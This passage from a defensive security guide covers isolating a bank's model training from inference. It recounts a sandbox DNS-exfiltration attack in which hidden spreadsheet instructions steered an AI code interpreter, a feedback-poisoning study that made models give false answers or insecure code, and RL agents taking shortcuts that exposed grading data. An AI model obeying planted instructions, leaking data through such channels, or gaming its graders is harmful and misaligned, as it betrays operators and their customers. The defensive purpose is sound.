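The arrows depend on which credentials the attacker has, and the attacker picks up more along the way, so the team works out the reach in rounds. It keeps a list R of systems the attacker has reached and a list C of credentials the attacker holds. At the start, R contains the model server and the attacker's own computer, and C contains every credential on the server. In each round, the team adds a system B to R if both of these are true:

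- Some system already in R has a route to B.
- B accepts a credential in C, or doesn't ask for one.

The team then adds to C any credentials stored in B, and repeats the process until a round adds nothing. Neither list shrinks, so the order in which the team checks the systems doesn't affect the result. The attacker can read encrypted data in R only if some credential in C has permission to use the decryption key.

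Suppose the bank at first runs the assistant, the fraud model and all the training jobs under a single role on one cluster, a group of machines it manages as a unit. One cloud storage area holds the transactions, the support records and the model files, all encrypted with one key that the role can use. Training jobs keep prepared copies of the support records on a file share that requires no login.

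An attacker on the assistant's server starts with the shared role's credentials. The first round adds the transaction store, the file share, the model files, the training machines and the cluster's administration interface. The second round adds the bank's central data stores, because the training machines hold data scientists' keys to them. The table lists each path and the change that closes it.

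| Path | Why it is open | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Server to training machines | Same segment, with internal ports open | A firewall that refuses connections between the two segments |
| Server to the file share | No login | The same firewall, plus a login on the share |
| Server to the transaction store | The shared role can read it | A separate role for the server, without that permission |
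| Attacker's own computer to the transaction store | Cloud storage accepts the role's credentials from anywhere | A storage policy that names the training role and the training network |
| Server to a misplaced encrypted backup | The shared role can use the key | A separate key that only the training role can use |
| Server to a base model that a training machine will load | The shared role can overwrite model files | Read-only access to the server's own model file |
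| Server to the administration interface | Any machine in the cluster can connect | A separate path for administrators |
| Server to the attacker's machines, carrying stolen data | The server can connect to any address | A short list of permitted destinations |

If the team repeats the exercise after these changes, the first round adds only the server's model file and the log collector. The second round adds nothing, as long as the collector holds no credentials that work elsewhere. If the collector also takes logs from the training machines, an intruder who broke into it might be able to reach the training network.

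### Separate segments and accounts

The bank puts its model servers in their own segment, behind a firewall that blocks every connection unless a rule allows it, a policy called default deny. If the firewall instead allowed every connection not on a blocklist, the servers could reach each new data store until someone added it to the list.

A rule also has to specify which side may open the connection. On the assistant's allow-list, the server opens the connections to the model store and the log collector. The training machines write finished models to the same store, so the server and the training machines never need to connect to each other directly.

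Reusing a security group for convenience can undo this separation. On Amazon's cloud, a security group is a named set of machines that share firewall rules. For training jobs that run on several machines, AWS's *Give SageMaker AI Training Jobs Access to Resources in Your Amazon VPC* tells customers to let members of a security group accept connections from each other, which the machines need to do to combine their gradients. If an engineer adds a model server to the same group, the rule lets that server connect to every training machine in it.

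In a draft on securing AI systems, NIST (2026) suggests that training pipelines, inference services and the programs that monitor models should each have a unique identity, with access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

The bank can go further and put training and inference in separate cloud accounts. A cloud account groups a customer's resources, bills and permissions. On Amazon's cloud, a role in one account can read another account's data only if both accounts permit it. A careless permission to "read all storage" in the inference account would then cover only that account's storage, which doesn't contain the transactions.

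A server can easily end up with overly broad permissions. The starter kit for Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running AI agents, creates a default role. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter's 'Sandbox' mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that this role could read every storage bucket in the customer's account and every password in its secrets store. Other published examples used the same role.

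### Rules on the storage itself

A separate network segment doesn't protect the transactions if the server's role can still read them, because cloud storage accepts a request with valid credentials from any computer on the internet.

The intruder can have the server print its credentials, copy them from the response, and use them on a computer at home. The request for the transactions then never passes through the bank's firewall. The credentials expire, usually after some hours, but copying all 1.2 TB over an ordinary 1 Gbps connection takes less than three hours.

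The bank therefore has to put an access policy on the store. AWS recommends a policy that makes storage accept requests only from the customer's own private network. The bank's policy should accept a request only if it comes from both the training role and the training segment. The store would then reject a request from someone who stole the training role's credentials and used them at home.

If the policy names the bank's entire private network, an intruder who uses stolen training credentials on the assistant's server passes both the credential check and the network check, because the server is on that network too.

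Encryption can provide another check. The bank keeps its encryption keys in a key service, which has its own list of the identities that may use each key. If someone gets the storage policy wrong or leaves a backup somewhere public, the data is still unreadable without the key. The NSA and its partner agencies advise keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a device that decrypts data on request.

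This works only if the bank uses separate keys for the model file and the transactions. The assistant's server has to decrypt its model file, so it needs permission to use that file's key. If the same key protects the transactions, the server can decrypt those too. Encryption also doesn't stop an intruder on a training machine from reading the data, because the machine's role must have permission to read it.

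### Outgoing traffic and administrators

The server's allow-list also covers egress, the traffic that leaves a segment, so an intruder's program can't download more tools, receive instructions from outside or upload what it finds to the attacker's machine.

Lists of permitted destinations often name domains, and a domain can cover more than the list's author intended. AWS's *Network architecture* describes some of the gaps in a sample design for running AI agents. The design permits all names ending in "amazonaws.com", which is broad, and a group of GitHub addresses that includes GitHub Pages, where a stranger could receive stolen data. It also filters only name lookups, so a program can get past it by connecting directly to an IP address.

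The storage service is a particular problem because the server has to fetch its model from there and attackers can rent storage from the same provider. The bank should allow connections only to its own storage and let the server's role write only to the logs.

An egress list won't stop data from leaving in the server's replies. The credential-collecting program that Hammouchi and Lenzini caught in their honeypot would have sent back what it collected this way. Capping the volume of outgoing traffic is a separate measure, most useful for protecting the weights.

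Administrators are the other group that needs access to both sides. An intruder on a model server could record an administrator's password at login and try it on the training machines. The agencies' guidance is to separate administrators from ordinary users, require administrators to prove their identity in more than one way, and have them work from computers reserved for administration. The bank could also give its administrators different accounts for the two sides, and set the training cluster's administration interface to accept connections only from the reserved computers.

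### Containers with no network and no credentials

In the strictest arrangement, the model runs in a container with no network routes or credentials. AWS offers this as a setting called network isolation in SageMaker, its service for training and running models.

When the bank starts its fraud model with this setting on, SageMaker, running outside the container, uses the bank's role to download the model file. According to AWS's *How does my SageMaker container access Amazon S3 data and push logs*, processes on the same machine fetch the data, make it available to the container, and pass on the container's logs. If the bank connects SageMaker to its private network, AWS normally creates two virtual network cards, one for the container and one for storage traffic. With isolation on, it creates only the storage card.

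AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026) states that an isolated container cannot make outgoing connections to any service, including Amazon's own storage, and that no AWS credentials are available inside it. An intruder who got code running there would still have the weights and the payments in progress. But the *ModeLeak* attack on Google's serving side, in which a tampered model copied other teams' models, depended on having an account, and the isolated container has no credentials for one.

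The setting has several limits:

- It is off by default. SageMaker containers can otherwise reach the internet, and AWS itself warns that malicious code in a software library could use this to send data out.
- The bank has to turn it on for each training job and each model, so an engineer can forget.
- Two of AWS's ready-made containers, one of them for reinforcement learning, don't support it because they need direct access to storage.
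- A model that runs in isolation can't look anything up. The payment system would have to include the customer's recent figures with each payment.
- In a training job that spans several machines, the containers can still communicate with each other. AWS describes no such exception for inference, so the bank probably couldn't split prefill from decode under this setting.

An isolated training container still receives the corpus it trains on, but malicious code inside the container can't send the corpus anywhere.

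The role still exists outside the container, so an intruder who escaped onto the machine beneath it might be able to use the role's permissions. The bank should therefore give the role as few permissions as it would if the container held the credentials.

### Where the filter has to run

One of the three platforms that Wiz's researchers broke into was SAP AI Core, which companies use to train and run models. Wiz's *SAPwned* (2024) describes how they signed up as an ordinary customer and got past the filter meant to confine them.

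Wiz submitted a training job that ran its own code, as SAP allowed customers to do. SAP ran the job in a pod, a small group of containers that share a network connection. Another container in the pod ran Istio, a program that checks network traffic, and Istio blocked nearly all connections to SAP's internal network.

SAP rejected jobs that asked for obviously dangerous settings, such as running as root, the user with full control, but it accepted any other user number. Istio ran as user 1337, and the rules that sent the pod's traffic to Istio for checking exempted Istio's own traffic. Wiz set its job to run as user 1337, so the job's traffic was exempt too. Another setting that SAP had overlooked let the job see into Istio's container, where Wiz found a token for reading the network's configuration.

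Behind the filter, hardly anything required a login. Wiz found six file shares that anyone on the network could read or change, holding customers' code and training datasets sorted by customer number. A logging program exposed the keys to its cloud storage. Tiller, a program that installs software on the cluster, accepted commands from anyone, and Wiz used it to gain full control of the cluster. With that control, Wiz could access the keys that customers had stored for their own cloud accounts, which it demonstrated by retrieving keys it had stored itself.

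On SAP's network, only the lack of a route kept a customer's job from reaching other customers' training data. Once Wiz had a route, it didn't need a credential. Wiz concluded that proper logins on the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident.

Wiz reported the flaws in January 2024. SAP made a first fix in mid-February, but Wiz got around it within two weeks, and SAP finished the fixes in May. Wiz says no customer data was compromised.

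The filter failed because it ran next to the code it was meant to control, and the code could impersonate it. The bank should enforce its rules somewhere that an intruder who fully controls the model server can't change them, such as a separate firewall, a network switch or the cloud provider's own network. Amazon's security groups, for example, work outside the rented machine. Even then, the bank has to check that the server's role doesn't include permission to edit the firewall rules.

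### Filtering RDMA

Where traffic is filtered matters more with RDMA, because the data bypasses any firewall in the operating system. An operator can put software between the program and the network card to inspect the traffic, but this uses processor time and loses some of the speed that people buy RDMA for.

An ordinary Google Cloud network refuses incoming connections unless a firewall rule allows them. Google Cloud also offers firewall rules for its RDMA networks, but its *RDMA network profiles* explains that these networks allow traffic in both directions unless a rule forbids it. An operator who moved servers onto an RDMA network and assumed the usual default would have no filter, and Google Cloud doesn't log the traffic that these default rules let through.

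The rules that the bank can add for RDMA over Ethernet apply only to incoming traffic, and they treat each packet separately instead of tracking connections. The bank can therefore stop the training machines from accepting packets from a compromised model server, but it can't stop the server from sending them, so the rules that protect the training machines matter most.

If the bank rented whole machines, an intruder with full control of one could also try to tamper with its network card. Oracle, which rents out GPU clusters, notes in an engineering post that with RDMA, a cloud provider also has to defend the network cards, and advises assuming that customers will test them. One answer is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor that the operator can manage separately from the machine it sits in. Slides from the Linux networking conference Netdev describe moving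 network rules onto these cards. According to the slides, the KV cache travels from prefill to decode machines unencrypted because the usual encryption tools work in the operating system and can't process RDMA traffic.

More simply, the bank can put the assistant's servers and the training machines on separate RDMA networks with no cable between them, so the separation doesn't depend on anyone configuring a rule correctly.

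### The channel that Amazon left open

A program that can't open connections may still send data out if it can look up domain names. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore includes a code interpreter, a sandbox in which AI agents run the code they write. AWS had advertised its sandbox mode as offering "complete isolation with no external access". In September 2025, BeyondTrust had the sandbox try to contact an outside web address. The connection failed, but the DNS lookup for the address reached a server that BeyondTrust was monitoring.

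Whoever owns a domain can run the server that answers lookups for every name under it. A program can therefore send data to the owner by looking up a name that contains the data. The owner can send instructions back by encoding them in the numerical address that the server returns. BeyondTrust used this to run commands in the sandbox from outside and to copy test files out of cloud storage.

The method is slow. Each lookup in BeyondTrust's version carried up to 60 characters of encoded text, or 45 bytes of data, so the bank's 4 GB of support records would take about 89 million lookups. But a set of cloud credentials is usually less than 2 KB, so it would take fewer than 50. The attacker could then use the credentials to copy the data at full speed from their own computer, unless the storage policy blocked that access.

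An attacker wouldn't have needed a software flaw to get code into the sandbox, because the sandbox is meant to run code that an AI model writes. BeyondTrust hid its instructions in a spreadsheet file for the model to read.

AWS reproduced the problem within days. It released a fix in November 2025, withdrew it, and told BeyondTrust in December that it would change the documentation instead. When BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, AWS responded that its services were "operating as expected". It said that sandbox mode needed DNS so that programs could use Amazon's storage, and that customers who wanted complete isolation should use VPC mode, which connects the sandbox to the customer's own private network. AWS's *Resource management* now uses the wording "limited external network access to AWS services". In April 2026, after the publicity, AWS closed the channel.

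Unit 42 found the same leak independently and reported it to AWS in November 2025. AWS gave Unit 42 more detailed advice, suggesting that customers in VPC mode could add a DNS firewall, which restricts the names a network can look up.

On AWS, a private network with no internet connection still needs a DNS firewall to block outside lookups. Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested the modes on 26 April, after the repair. Sandbox mode no longer looked up outside names and could connect only to Amazon's storage. In VPC mode, on a private network with no internet connection, the sandbox could still look up google.com, because Amazon's standard name server passes lookups to the outside world even when the network has no other way out. The outside lookups stopped when Gebala added a DNS firewall that permitted only names ending in "amazonaws.com". Gebala did not extract data through the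 lookups.

Even after the repair, VPC mode, which AWS recommended for complete isolation, leaked through DNS unless the customer added a DNS firewall, while sandbox mode no longer did. AWS's automated compliance check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, still fails any interpreter in sandbox mode and passes any in VPC mode. Because the check covers only the mode, a bank that relied on it could pass with unrestricted DNS.

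The bank's assistant needs to look up only the addresses of the model store and the log collector, so the bank can give it a name server that lists just those two. SageMaker's isolated containers have no network card of their own, which should rule out lookups too, but the AgentCore episode is a good reason to test this by attempting one.

### What official guidance asks for

*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, the 2024 guidance from NSA, CISA and five other agencies, covers most of these layers in general terms. Besides its advice on keys and administrators, it asks organizations to:

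- protect the boundary between the AI system and the rest of their computing, and look for blind spots in that protection;
- run models inside hardened containers or virtual machines, monitor the network, and configure firewalls with allow-lists;
- identify and protect any private data they will use for training or fine-tuning;
- keep the weights in a vault or a tightly restricted zone of their own, with two people required to approve access;
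- switch off hardware communication features that they don't need;
- have a way to cut all incoming connections to the model in a major incident.

The agencies wrote it for organizations that run models developed by someone else, so it concentrates on the deployed system and its weights. It recommends protecting training data but doesn't set out a boundary between training and inference. The bank trains its fraud model and fine-tunes its assistant, so it would have to work out that boundary itself.

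NIST is slowly writing more specific guidance in the form of overlays, which adapt its catalog of security controls for US federal computer systems to particular uses of AI. Its draft on identities comes from an outline of the first overlay, which covers models that make predictions from data, such as the bank's fraud model. The outline also includes a control on preventing data theft at the boundary. It is based on the assumption that ordinary IT methods may be enough to prevent theft during training, and it focuses on what could leak from the model once it is in use, including training data. Controls on partitioning systems and isolating processes are only listed as proposed additions and have no text yet.

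NIST planned to release a full draft of this overlay by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. In October 2026 it renamed the project to comply with a presidential order that tells federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The January outline was still the newest draft on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. NIST says organizations can adopt as much or as little of the overlays as they like, so even the finished version won't require the bank to separate anything.

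## What still has to cross the boundary, and how can it cross safely?

The bank can block its model servers from reaching the transaction store, but it can't completely separate the serving and training sides. The servers need a new model after each training run, and the training side needs feedback on the current model's performance. Both sides also need software and monitoring.

| What crosses | From | To | What could go wrong |
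|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Training | Inference | A tampered file takes over the server or changes the model's behavior |
| Request logs and user feedback | Inference | Training | False records spoil the next model, or attack the program that reads them |
| Drift measurements | Inference | Training | False readings cause or prevent retraining |
| Software images | A build service | Both | One altered image compromises both sides |
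| Monitoring data | Both | Collectors | A shared collector becomes a path between the sides |

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, and it can make the model less accurate. For example, customers may move from cards to phone payments. A software image is a packaged copy of a program with everything it needs to run. The fraud model also needs recent figures about each customer, which a feature store can supply.

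Images and monitoring data are the simplest to handle. A build service can write images to a registry that both sides can only read, so an intruder on a model server can't alter an image that a training machine will later run. Each side can send its monitoring data to its own collector. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand edition of supply-chain guidance that agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026, also recommends separate management networks with their own logins and audit records.

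### One release of the fraud model

If the training machines write directly to the store that the servers read, nobody checks a model before a server loads it. The bank can add a check by putting a staging area and a release service between the two, each with its own permissions:

1. The training job saves the finished weights to the staging area. Its role can add files there but can't write to the model store.
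2. The release service copies the file into an isolated container, scans it, and tests the model on past payments.
3. If the model passes, the release service signs it, copies it to the model store, and adds its version to a list of approved models.
4. The inference side downloads the approved version, verifies the signature, and loads the model. Its role can read the model store but can't write to it.

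Neither side has a login or a network route to the other. An intruder on the model server can fetch the model the server already holds, but can't replace it. An intruder on a training machine can submit a bad model, but the model still has to pass the release service's tests.

NCSC-NZ recommends a registry of approved versions like the one in step 3. The agencies also warn that a comparison with historical data is invalid if an attacker has altered that data. The bank should therefore keep its test payments where neither the training role nor the server's role can change them.

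### Files that contain only numbers

A pickle file can run code when a program loads it, so the release service should refuse pickles and accept a format such as safetensors, which contains no instructions to call functions. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes the layout as a header of at most 100 MB that lists the blocks of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves.

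A safe format doesn't protect against mistakes in the program that reads it. The format involved in Ollama's memory leak also stores numbers, but Ollama didn't check the stated sizes. The files that come with the weights can also be dangerous. In January 2026 Unit 42 described flaws in three libraries, from Apple, Salesforce and NVIDIA, that read a model's settings and called whatever function the settings named. An attacker could run code without changing the weights. Unit 42 had seen no real attacks of this kind by December 2025, and all three developers have fixed their libraries.

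Some models also come with their own loading scripts, which *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) examines as a separate risk. The bank can avoid this risk by keeping all loading code in the server's software image and sending only weights and plain settings through the release service.

*PickleBall* (2025) found that publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version next to it, and that downloads of pickle models were still rising. The release service should therefore copy only the files it has approved, not the whole folder.

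Scanners help, but attackers can evade them with code that waits before acting or checks whether it is running in a test. NCSC-NZ recommends considering scanners but notes that their effectiveness can be hard to verify. Refusing any format that can contain code is more reliable than trying to recognize malicious code.

### What a signature proves

To sign a model, the release service computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. It then signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can recompute the hashes and confirm that the files are the ones the key's holder signed.

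Anyone who steals a long-lived private key can sign other files with it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to avoid keeping such a key. The training program proves its workload identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log records each signing, so an insider can't secretly release a model in the organization's name.

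*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing models during training and verifying the signature at every later use. The bank could have the training job sign the file too, so that the release service could confirm where it came from. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalog, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

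The signature doesn't show that the model is safe. If an attacker plants false examples in the training data and the model passes its tests, the release service will still sign it.

An attacker who controls the storage could also misuse a genuine signature by swapping in an older signed version, perhaps one with a known weakness, or another model signed by the same organization (Kliukovkin, 2026, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*). The server therefore has to verify the signature and also check the model's name and version against the approved list. If the bank needs to return to an older model, it can change the list.

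An attacker could also delete the signature, so the server must refuse to start if the signature is missing or the checking program crashes. An attacker who controls the storage can then stop new servers from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts as the better outcome.

The program that downloads the file is the best place for the check, because a check made earlier, when the cluster approves a new server, can't cover data that hasn't arrived yet. Kliukovkin also measured how much time the check adds for files of 140 GB, the size of the bank's 70-billion-weight assistant. The download took about 37 minutes, and computing the hash as the data arrived added less than 0.1%. Rereading the whole file to compute the hash added 20 minutes. As of July 2026, the maintainers of KServe, a widely used serving platform, were still reviewing Kliukovkin's proposal to add this check.

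Many operators also change a model after its maker has signed it, for example by quantizing it, which means storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Often a third party does the quantizing. The maker's signature doesn't cover the new file. The third party can sign it, but that signature would still verify if the third party had tampered with the model before signing.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) tested whether outsiders could repeat the conversion and compare results. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized models and found that none recorded the software environment that produced the files. In a trial on four of them, the published information wasn't enough to reproduce any of the main files exactly. After working out two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files on one type of processor. If the bank quantizes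 its assistant, it should do so before the release service tests and signs it, so that the signature covers the file that runs.

### Logs and feedback on the way back

An intruder who controls a model server can write anything to its logs, so the bank should treat them like a file from a stranger, even though they come from its own machine.

One risk is that a log could contain an exploit for the program that reads it. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began similarly, with a malicious dataset that ran code on a processing machine by exploiting a template in its settings and a loader that executed code supplied with it. The intruders then took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. If the bank's log reader ran under the training role, a malicious log could give an intruder the transactions even if the model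 server had no direct route to them.

The other risk is poisoning, in which false records change what the next model learns. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how far an ordinary user could do this through ratings alone. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give either a true answer or a false one, then gives the false answer a thumbs-up. The researchers retrained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 ratings, 200 of which were planted. On two-choice questions about an invented animal, the model picked the false answer 51% of the time, up from 5%. The rate rose to 65% when the planted prompts also included the question.

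The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. False facts rarely appeared until the researchers planted 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings, and even then in only 16% of answers. But 200 planted ratings made the model write insecure code in 60% of its answers to coding questions.

These attackers could only rate what the model had written, but an intruder on the bank's server could also write answers into the log. Hillel and colleagues also tested this stronger attack by putting invented answers and ratings directly into the training data. With the same 200 planted examples, the model gave the false answer on 97% of two-choice questions and 93% of open questions. Larger commercial models may be harder to influence, and their makers may filter feedback in ways the researchers couldn't test.

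The bank can reduce both risks by taking as little as possible from the model server. The payment system already records every payment, and investigators decide which were fraudulent, so the fraud model's next training run needs nothing from the server. For the assistant, the public gateway can log customers' messages and ratings. An intruder on the server could then send bad answers, but couldn't invent customers or their ratings.

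The records that still come from the server can pass through several checks:

- **Append-only collection.** The server's role can add records to a collector but can't read or delete them, so an intruder can't retrieve earlier conversations or remove evidence.
- **Quarantine.** NCSC-NZ recommends holding outside data on dedicated, isolated systems and moving it to internal ones only after testing. MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) lists this among the main additions to the guidance. The bank can apply the same rule to its own servers' logs.
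- **Schema checks.** A schema lists the fields a record may contain and the values each may have. A fraud score, for example, must be a number between 0 and 1. A small program with no network access or credentials rejects everything else and writes the accepted values to a new file.
- **Provenance records.** Each record carries the server, model version and time it came from. If the bank later finds that someone broke into a server on 3 May, it can remove everything that server sent from then on and retrain.

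Schema checks give the assistant little protection, because a false or abusive conversation is still valid text. If the bank uses a language model to sort the conversations, that model might also treat text in them as an instruction.

In *AI Data Security* (2025), NSA and partner agencies ask organizations to protect user feedback to the same standard as training data. They recommend signing data when it arrives and keeping its history in a signed, append-only database. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the organization should abort the run and audit the data. These measures would catch later changes to the data, but a false record from a compromised server would still get a valid signature on arrival.

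NSA also recommends searching for unusual data before training and, if there are few poisoned examples, adding clean data to outnumber them. Hillel and colleagues' results cast doubt on the second suggestion, because the number of planted ratings mattered far more than their share. With 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose a false financial headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% when there were none.

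The agencies suggest telling drift from an attack by how quickly the data changes, since drift is usually gradual and tampering more often causes abrupt changes. But an attacker could add false records slowly. The bank should also calculate drift from the payment system's records, because a compromised server could report that nothing had changed.

### When training needs its own model servers

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the scores of its own answers, so the training cluster has to run model servers, sometimes a great many. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system configured with up to 8,576 GPUs for generating answers and 1,920 for updating the weights.

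The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single cluster in which training machines repeatedly send new weights to the machines that generate answers, which send their answers back. The release procedure is impractical between these two groups. Scanning and signing every update would slow the run for little benefit, because both groups are already on the training side.

Code that the model writes is a greater danger. A coding model has to run its programs to find out whether they work, and nobody has checked them first. *LEGO-RL* (2026) starts a fresh, isolated sandbox for every attempt. *Avalon-M1* (2026) runs its environments under gVisor, which puts an extra layer between a program and the machine's operating system. It also gives each session that runs code its own sandbox with restricted network access. Mellum2's code sandbox and scoring programs can run on a separate cluster.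 In the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a gateway carries all traffic between the model and the environments where it acts.

Performance and convenience explain much of this design. Mellum2's developers moved scoring elsewhere so that it wouldn't compete for GPUs, and KAT-Coder's gateway lets the trainer work with different coding tools. The same divisions also give the bank places to put security controls.

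If the bank used reinforcement learning to improve its assistant, the machines generating answers would see support records in their prompts, but only the jobs that prepare the data would need credentials for the full store. Each sandbox would receive one task, with no credentials and no route to the store or the internet. The scoring program should keep the correct answers outside the sandbox, because LEGO-RL reports that agents took shortcuts that exposed grading information.

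The bank should also keep these servers separate from the ones its customers use. A training run needs a way to load new weights into a running server, and NEAR AI's attacker broke in through a control function of that kind. The assistant's production servers can load a signed model at startup and leave the function switched off. The bank should not use them for training, even at night, because an intruder already on one would then receive training prompts and could send back poisoned answers.

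Frequent retraining is easier to fit into the release procedure. If the bank retrains its fraud model every night, it can test candidates on a model server inside the training cluster and send only the best one to the staging area. The release service can scan and test it automatically, and keep the current model in use if the new one fails.

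## How does a feature store join the two sides, and what can column-level access control do?

The fraud model needs recent figures about each customer. These change all day, and the bank calculates them from the same records it trains on. Many companies use a feature store to supply such figures for both training and inference. In the bank's design, the feature store is the only place where a model server regularly reads stored customer data, so the server's permissions there determine how much of that data an intruder can get.

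### One definition for both sides

A feature is one input to a model, such as the number of payments a customer made in the past 24 hours. Without a feature store, the bank could easily end up with two separate pieces of code for calculating the same feature. A data scientist would write a database query to calculate it for five years of past payments, and an engineer would write other code to calculate it for each new payment.

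Suppose the query ignores declined payments and the engineer's code counts them. If a thief has nine payments declined before one goes through, the count is 1 in the training data and 10 in service. The model's scores get worse because the count no longer means what it meant in training, and no error message appears. Engineers call this training-serving skew.

With a feature store, the bank defines each feature once, and both training and inference use the result. Google Cloud's *About Vertex AI Feature Store* describes the usual parts. The offline store holds recent and historical values, mostly for training. The online store holds the latest values, which a model server looks up by a key such as the customer number. A job copies the latest values from the offline store to the online store.

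If the bank's offline store has one row per customer per day for five years, it contains about 18 billion rows, which are as sensitive as the transactions they are derived from. The online store needs only 10 million rows, one per customer.

*Feature Store and Model Serving*, from the data platform company Databricks, lists three ways to run the copying job, which are an incremental copy on a schedule, a continuous copy and a one-time full copy. Google's job can also run on a schedule or continuously, but according to Google Cloud's *Create a feature view instance*, the continuous version copies only new records, not changes or deletions. If the bank used continuous copying and deleted a former customer's rows from the offline store, the online store would keep that customer's last figures.

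The copying job is the only program that has to read one store and write to the other. The bank should run it on the training side under its own workload identity, so that the model server never holds a credential for the offline store.

Google's default settings make it harder to keep a model server away from training data. A feature view is a set of features that the online store serves, and each view uses an account to read its source tables. By default, all views in a project share one account, so anyone with permission to create a view can reach the project's feature data in BigQuery. If the model server's role had that permission, an intruder could create a new view and have Google copy training tables into the online store. The bank can give each view its own account, and it has no reason to let a model server create views.

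AWS's *Security and access control* suggests a setup in which production accounts can access both the online and offline stores, but the bank's serving account needs only the online one. AWS also lets a customer keep a feature group (a table of features) in one cloud account and share it with another. According to AWS's *Enabling cross account access*, read-only sharing lets the second account fetch records and see descriptions of the group.

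### Values as they stood at the time

To train the fraud model, the bank has to pair each past payment with the features as they were when the payment arrived. It does this with a point-in-time join. For a payment made at time *t*, the join picks the most recent feature value timestamped at or before *t*.

Suppose that at midnight each day the store counts one customer's payments over the previous 24 hours. The count is 2 at the start of 1 March and 3 at the start of 2 March. A thief begins using the customer's card on the morning of 2 March, so the count is 19 at the start of 3 March.

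| Payment | Label | Value from the point-in-time join | Newest value in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 14:00 | Genuine | 2 | 19 |
| 2 March, 09:30 | Genuine | 3 | 19 |
| 2 March, 10:15 | Fraud | 3 | 19 |

If the bank used the newest value for every row, the model would learn that a count of 19 goes with fraud, even though the count was 3 when the thief's first payment arrived. The model would do very well in tests on past data, because those would contain the same mistake, but it would miss the first payment in real thefts.

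The join needs the full timestamped history, so it has to run on the training side. A model server needs only the newest row for one customer, but some settings can still copy the history to the inference side. Databricks publishes only the latest values if the engineer who created the offline table marked one of its columns as a time series. Otherwise it publishes every row, which for the bank would put 18 billion rows in the online store instead of 10 million. Databricks recommends publishing every row only for services that must look up the exact values from a past date.

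### How a query engine hides a column

Column-level access control lets an account read some columns of a table and not others. An ordinary storage permission can't do this, because it applies to whole files, and a table's files normally contain all of its columns. Instead, the account has to go through a query engine, a program that reads the files on its behalf:

1. The account sends the engine a query.
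2. The engine looks up which columns the rules allow that account to read.
3. The engine reads the files, using its own credentials.
4. The engine returns the permitted columns, and either leaves out the rest or replaces their values with masked ones.

A mask is a function that takes the real value and returns something else. For example, the bank could show whole card numbers to fraud investigators and only the last four digits to everyone else. Row filters similarly drop the rows for which a function returns false.

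Access rules don't restrict an account that can open the underlying files directly. Amazon SageMaker Feature Store applies its rules through Lake Formation, a service that manages permissions on tables. Since May 2026, customers have been able to turn on column and row rules when they create a feature group, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Feature Store now supports SageMaker Python SDK V3* (2026). AWS's *Enable Lake Formation with Feature Groups* also describes rules for individual cells, and warns that anyone with direct access to the storage can still read everything.

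Closing that gap takes a separate storage policy that denies direct reads. Amazon's tool logs a suggested policy as a warning, but the customer has to apply it. The customer must also choose between two modes. In hybrid mode, every account that could already read the table through its ordinary permissions still can, which is convenient during a migration. The other mode cuts those accounts off at once, which breaks any job that relied on the old permissions. An engineer who chooses hybrid mode and skips the warning could wrongly believe that the rules protect the table.

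In a worked example that predates the built-in feature and was last updated in 2022, AWS limited a data scientist to one customer's row and hid the columns for sex and marital status. When the data scientist queried the whole table through Athena, Amazon's query service, the result contained only that customer's row, without those two columns. The example also had to deny the data scientist's role direct access to the files, because the standard role could open the storage area that held them.

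Query engines can also leak hidden values through errors. Suppose an analyst can't see customers' balances but asks for every row where 1 divided by (balance − 5,000) is greater than zero. If the engine did the arithmetic before applying the mask, a divide-by-zero error would reveal that some customer's balance was exactly 5,000. Databricks' *Row filters and column masks* explains that its engine holds back operations that could fail in this way, even though this slows queries.

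A badly written rule can also let every row through. Databricks gives the example of a staff table whose filter should show only people with no department. The filter takes the department as a number, but the table stores it as text. With strict type checking off, Databricks silently turns each department name into an empty value, so everyone passes the filter and the query returns all four people with their salaries. With strict checking on, the query fails with an error. The bank should test each rule by logging in as the restricted account and checking what its queries return.

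A copy of a table may not keep the table's access rules. Databricks warns that a search index built from a table does not apply the masks and filters that administrators set through tags, and returns all the rows it copied. The bank would have to leave the sensitive columns out of the index.

Some engines cannot enforce column rules. AWS says that if a customer shares a table between cloud accounts and reads it with an outside engine such as Apache Spark, a program for processing large datasets, the customer must allow that engine to read the full table. A bank that used Spark and kept training and inference in separate accounts would lose its column rules on any table it shared between them.

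### What each product can restrict

The offline rules govern training jobs and data scientists. A model server reads from the online store, where the products differ a good deal.

| Product | Column rules on offline data | Narrowest permission to read features | How to serve only six features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon SageMaker | Yes, but off by default | One feature group | Put them in their own group |
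| Databricks | Yes, masks and filters | One table | Put them in their own table |
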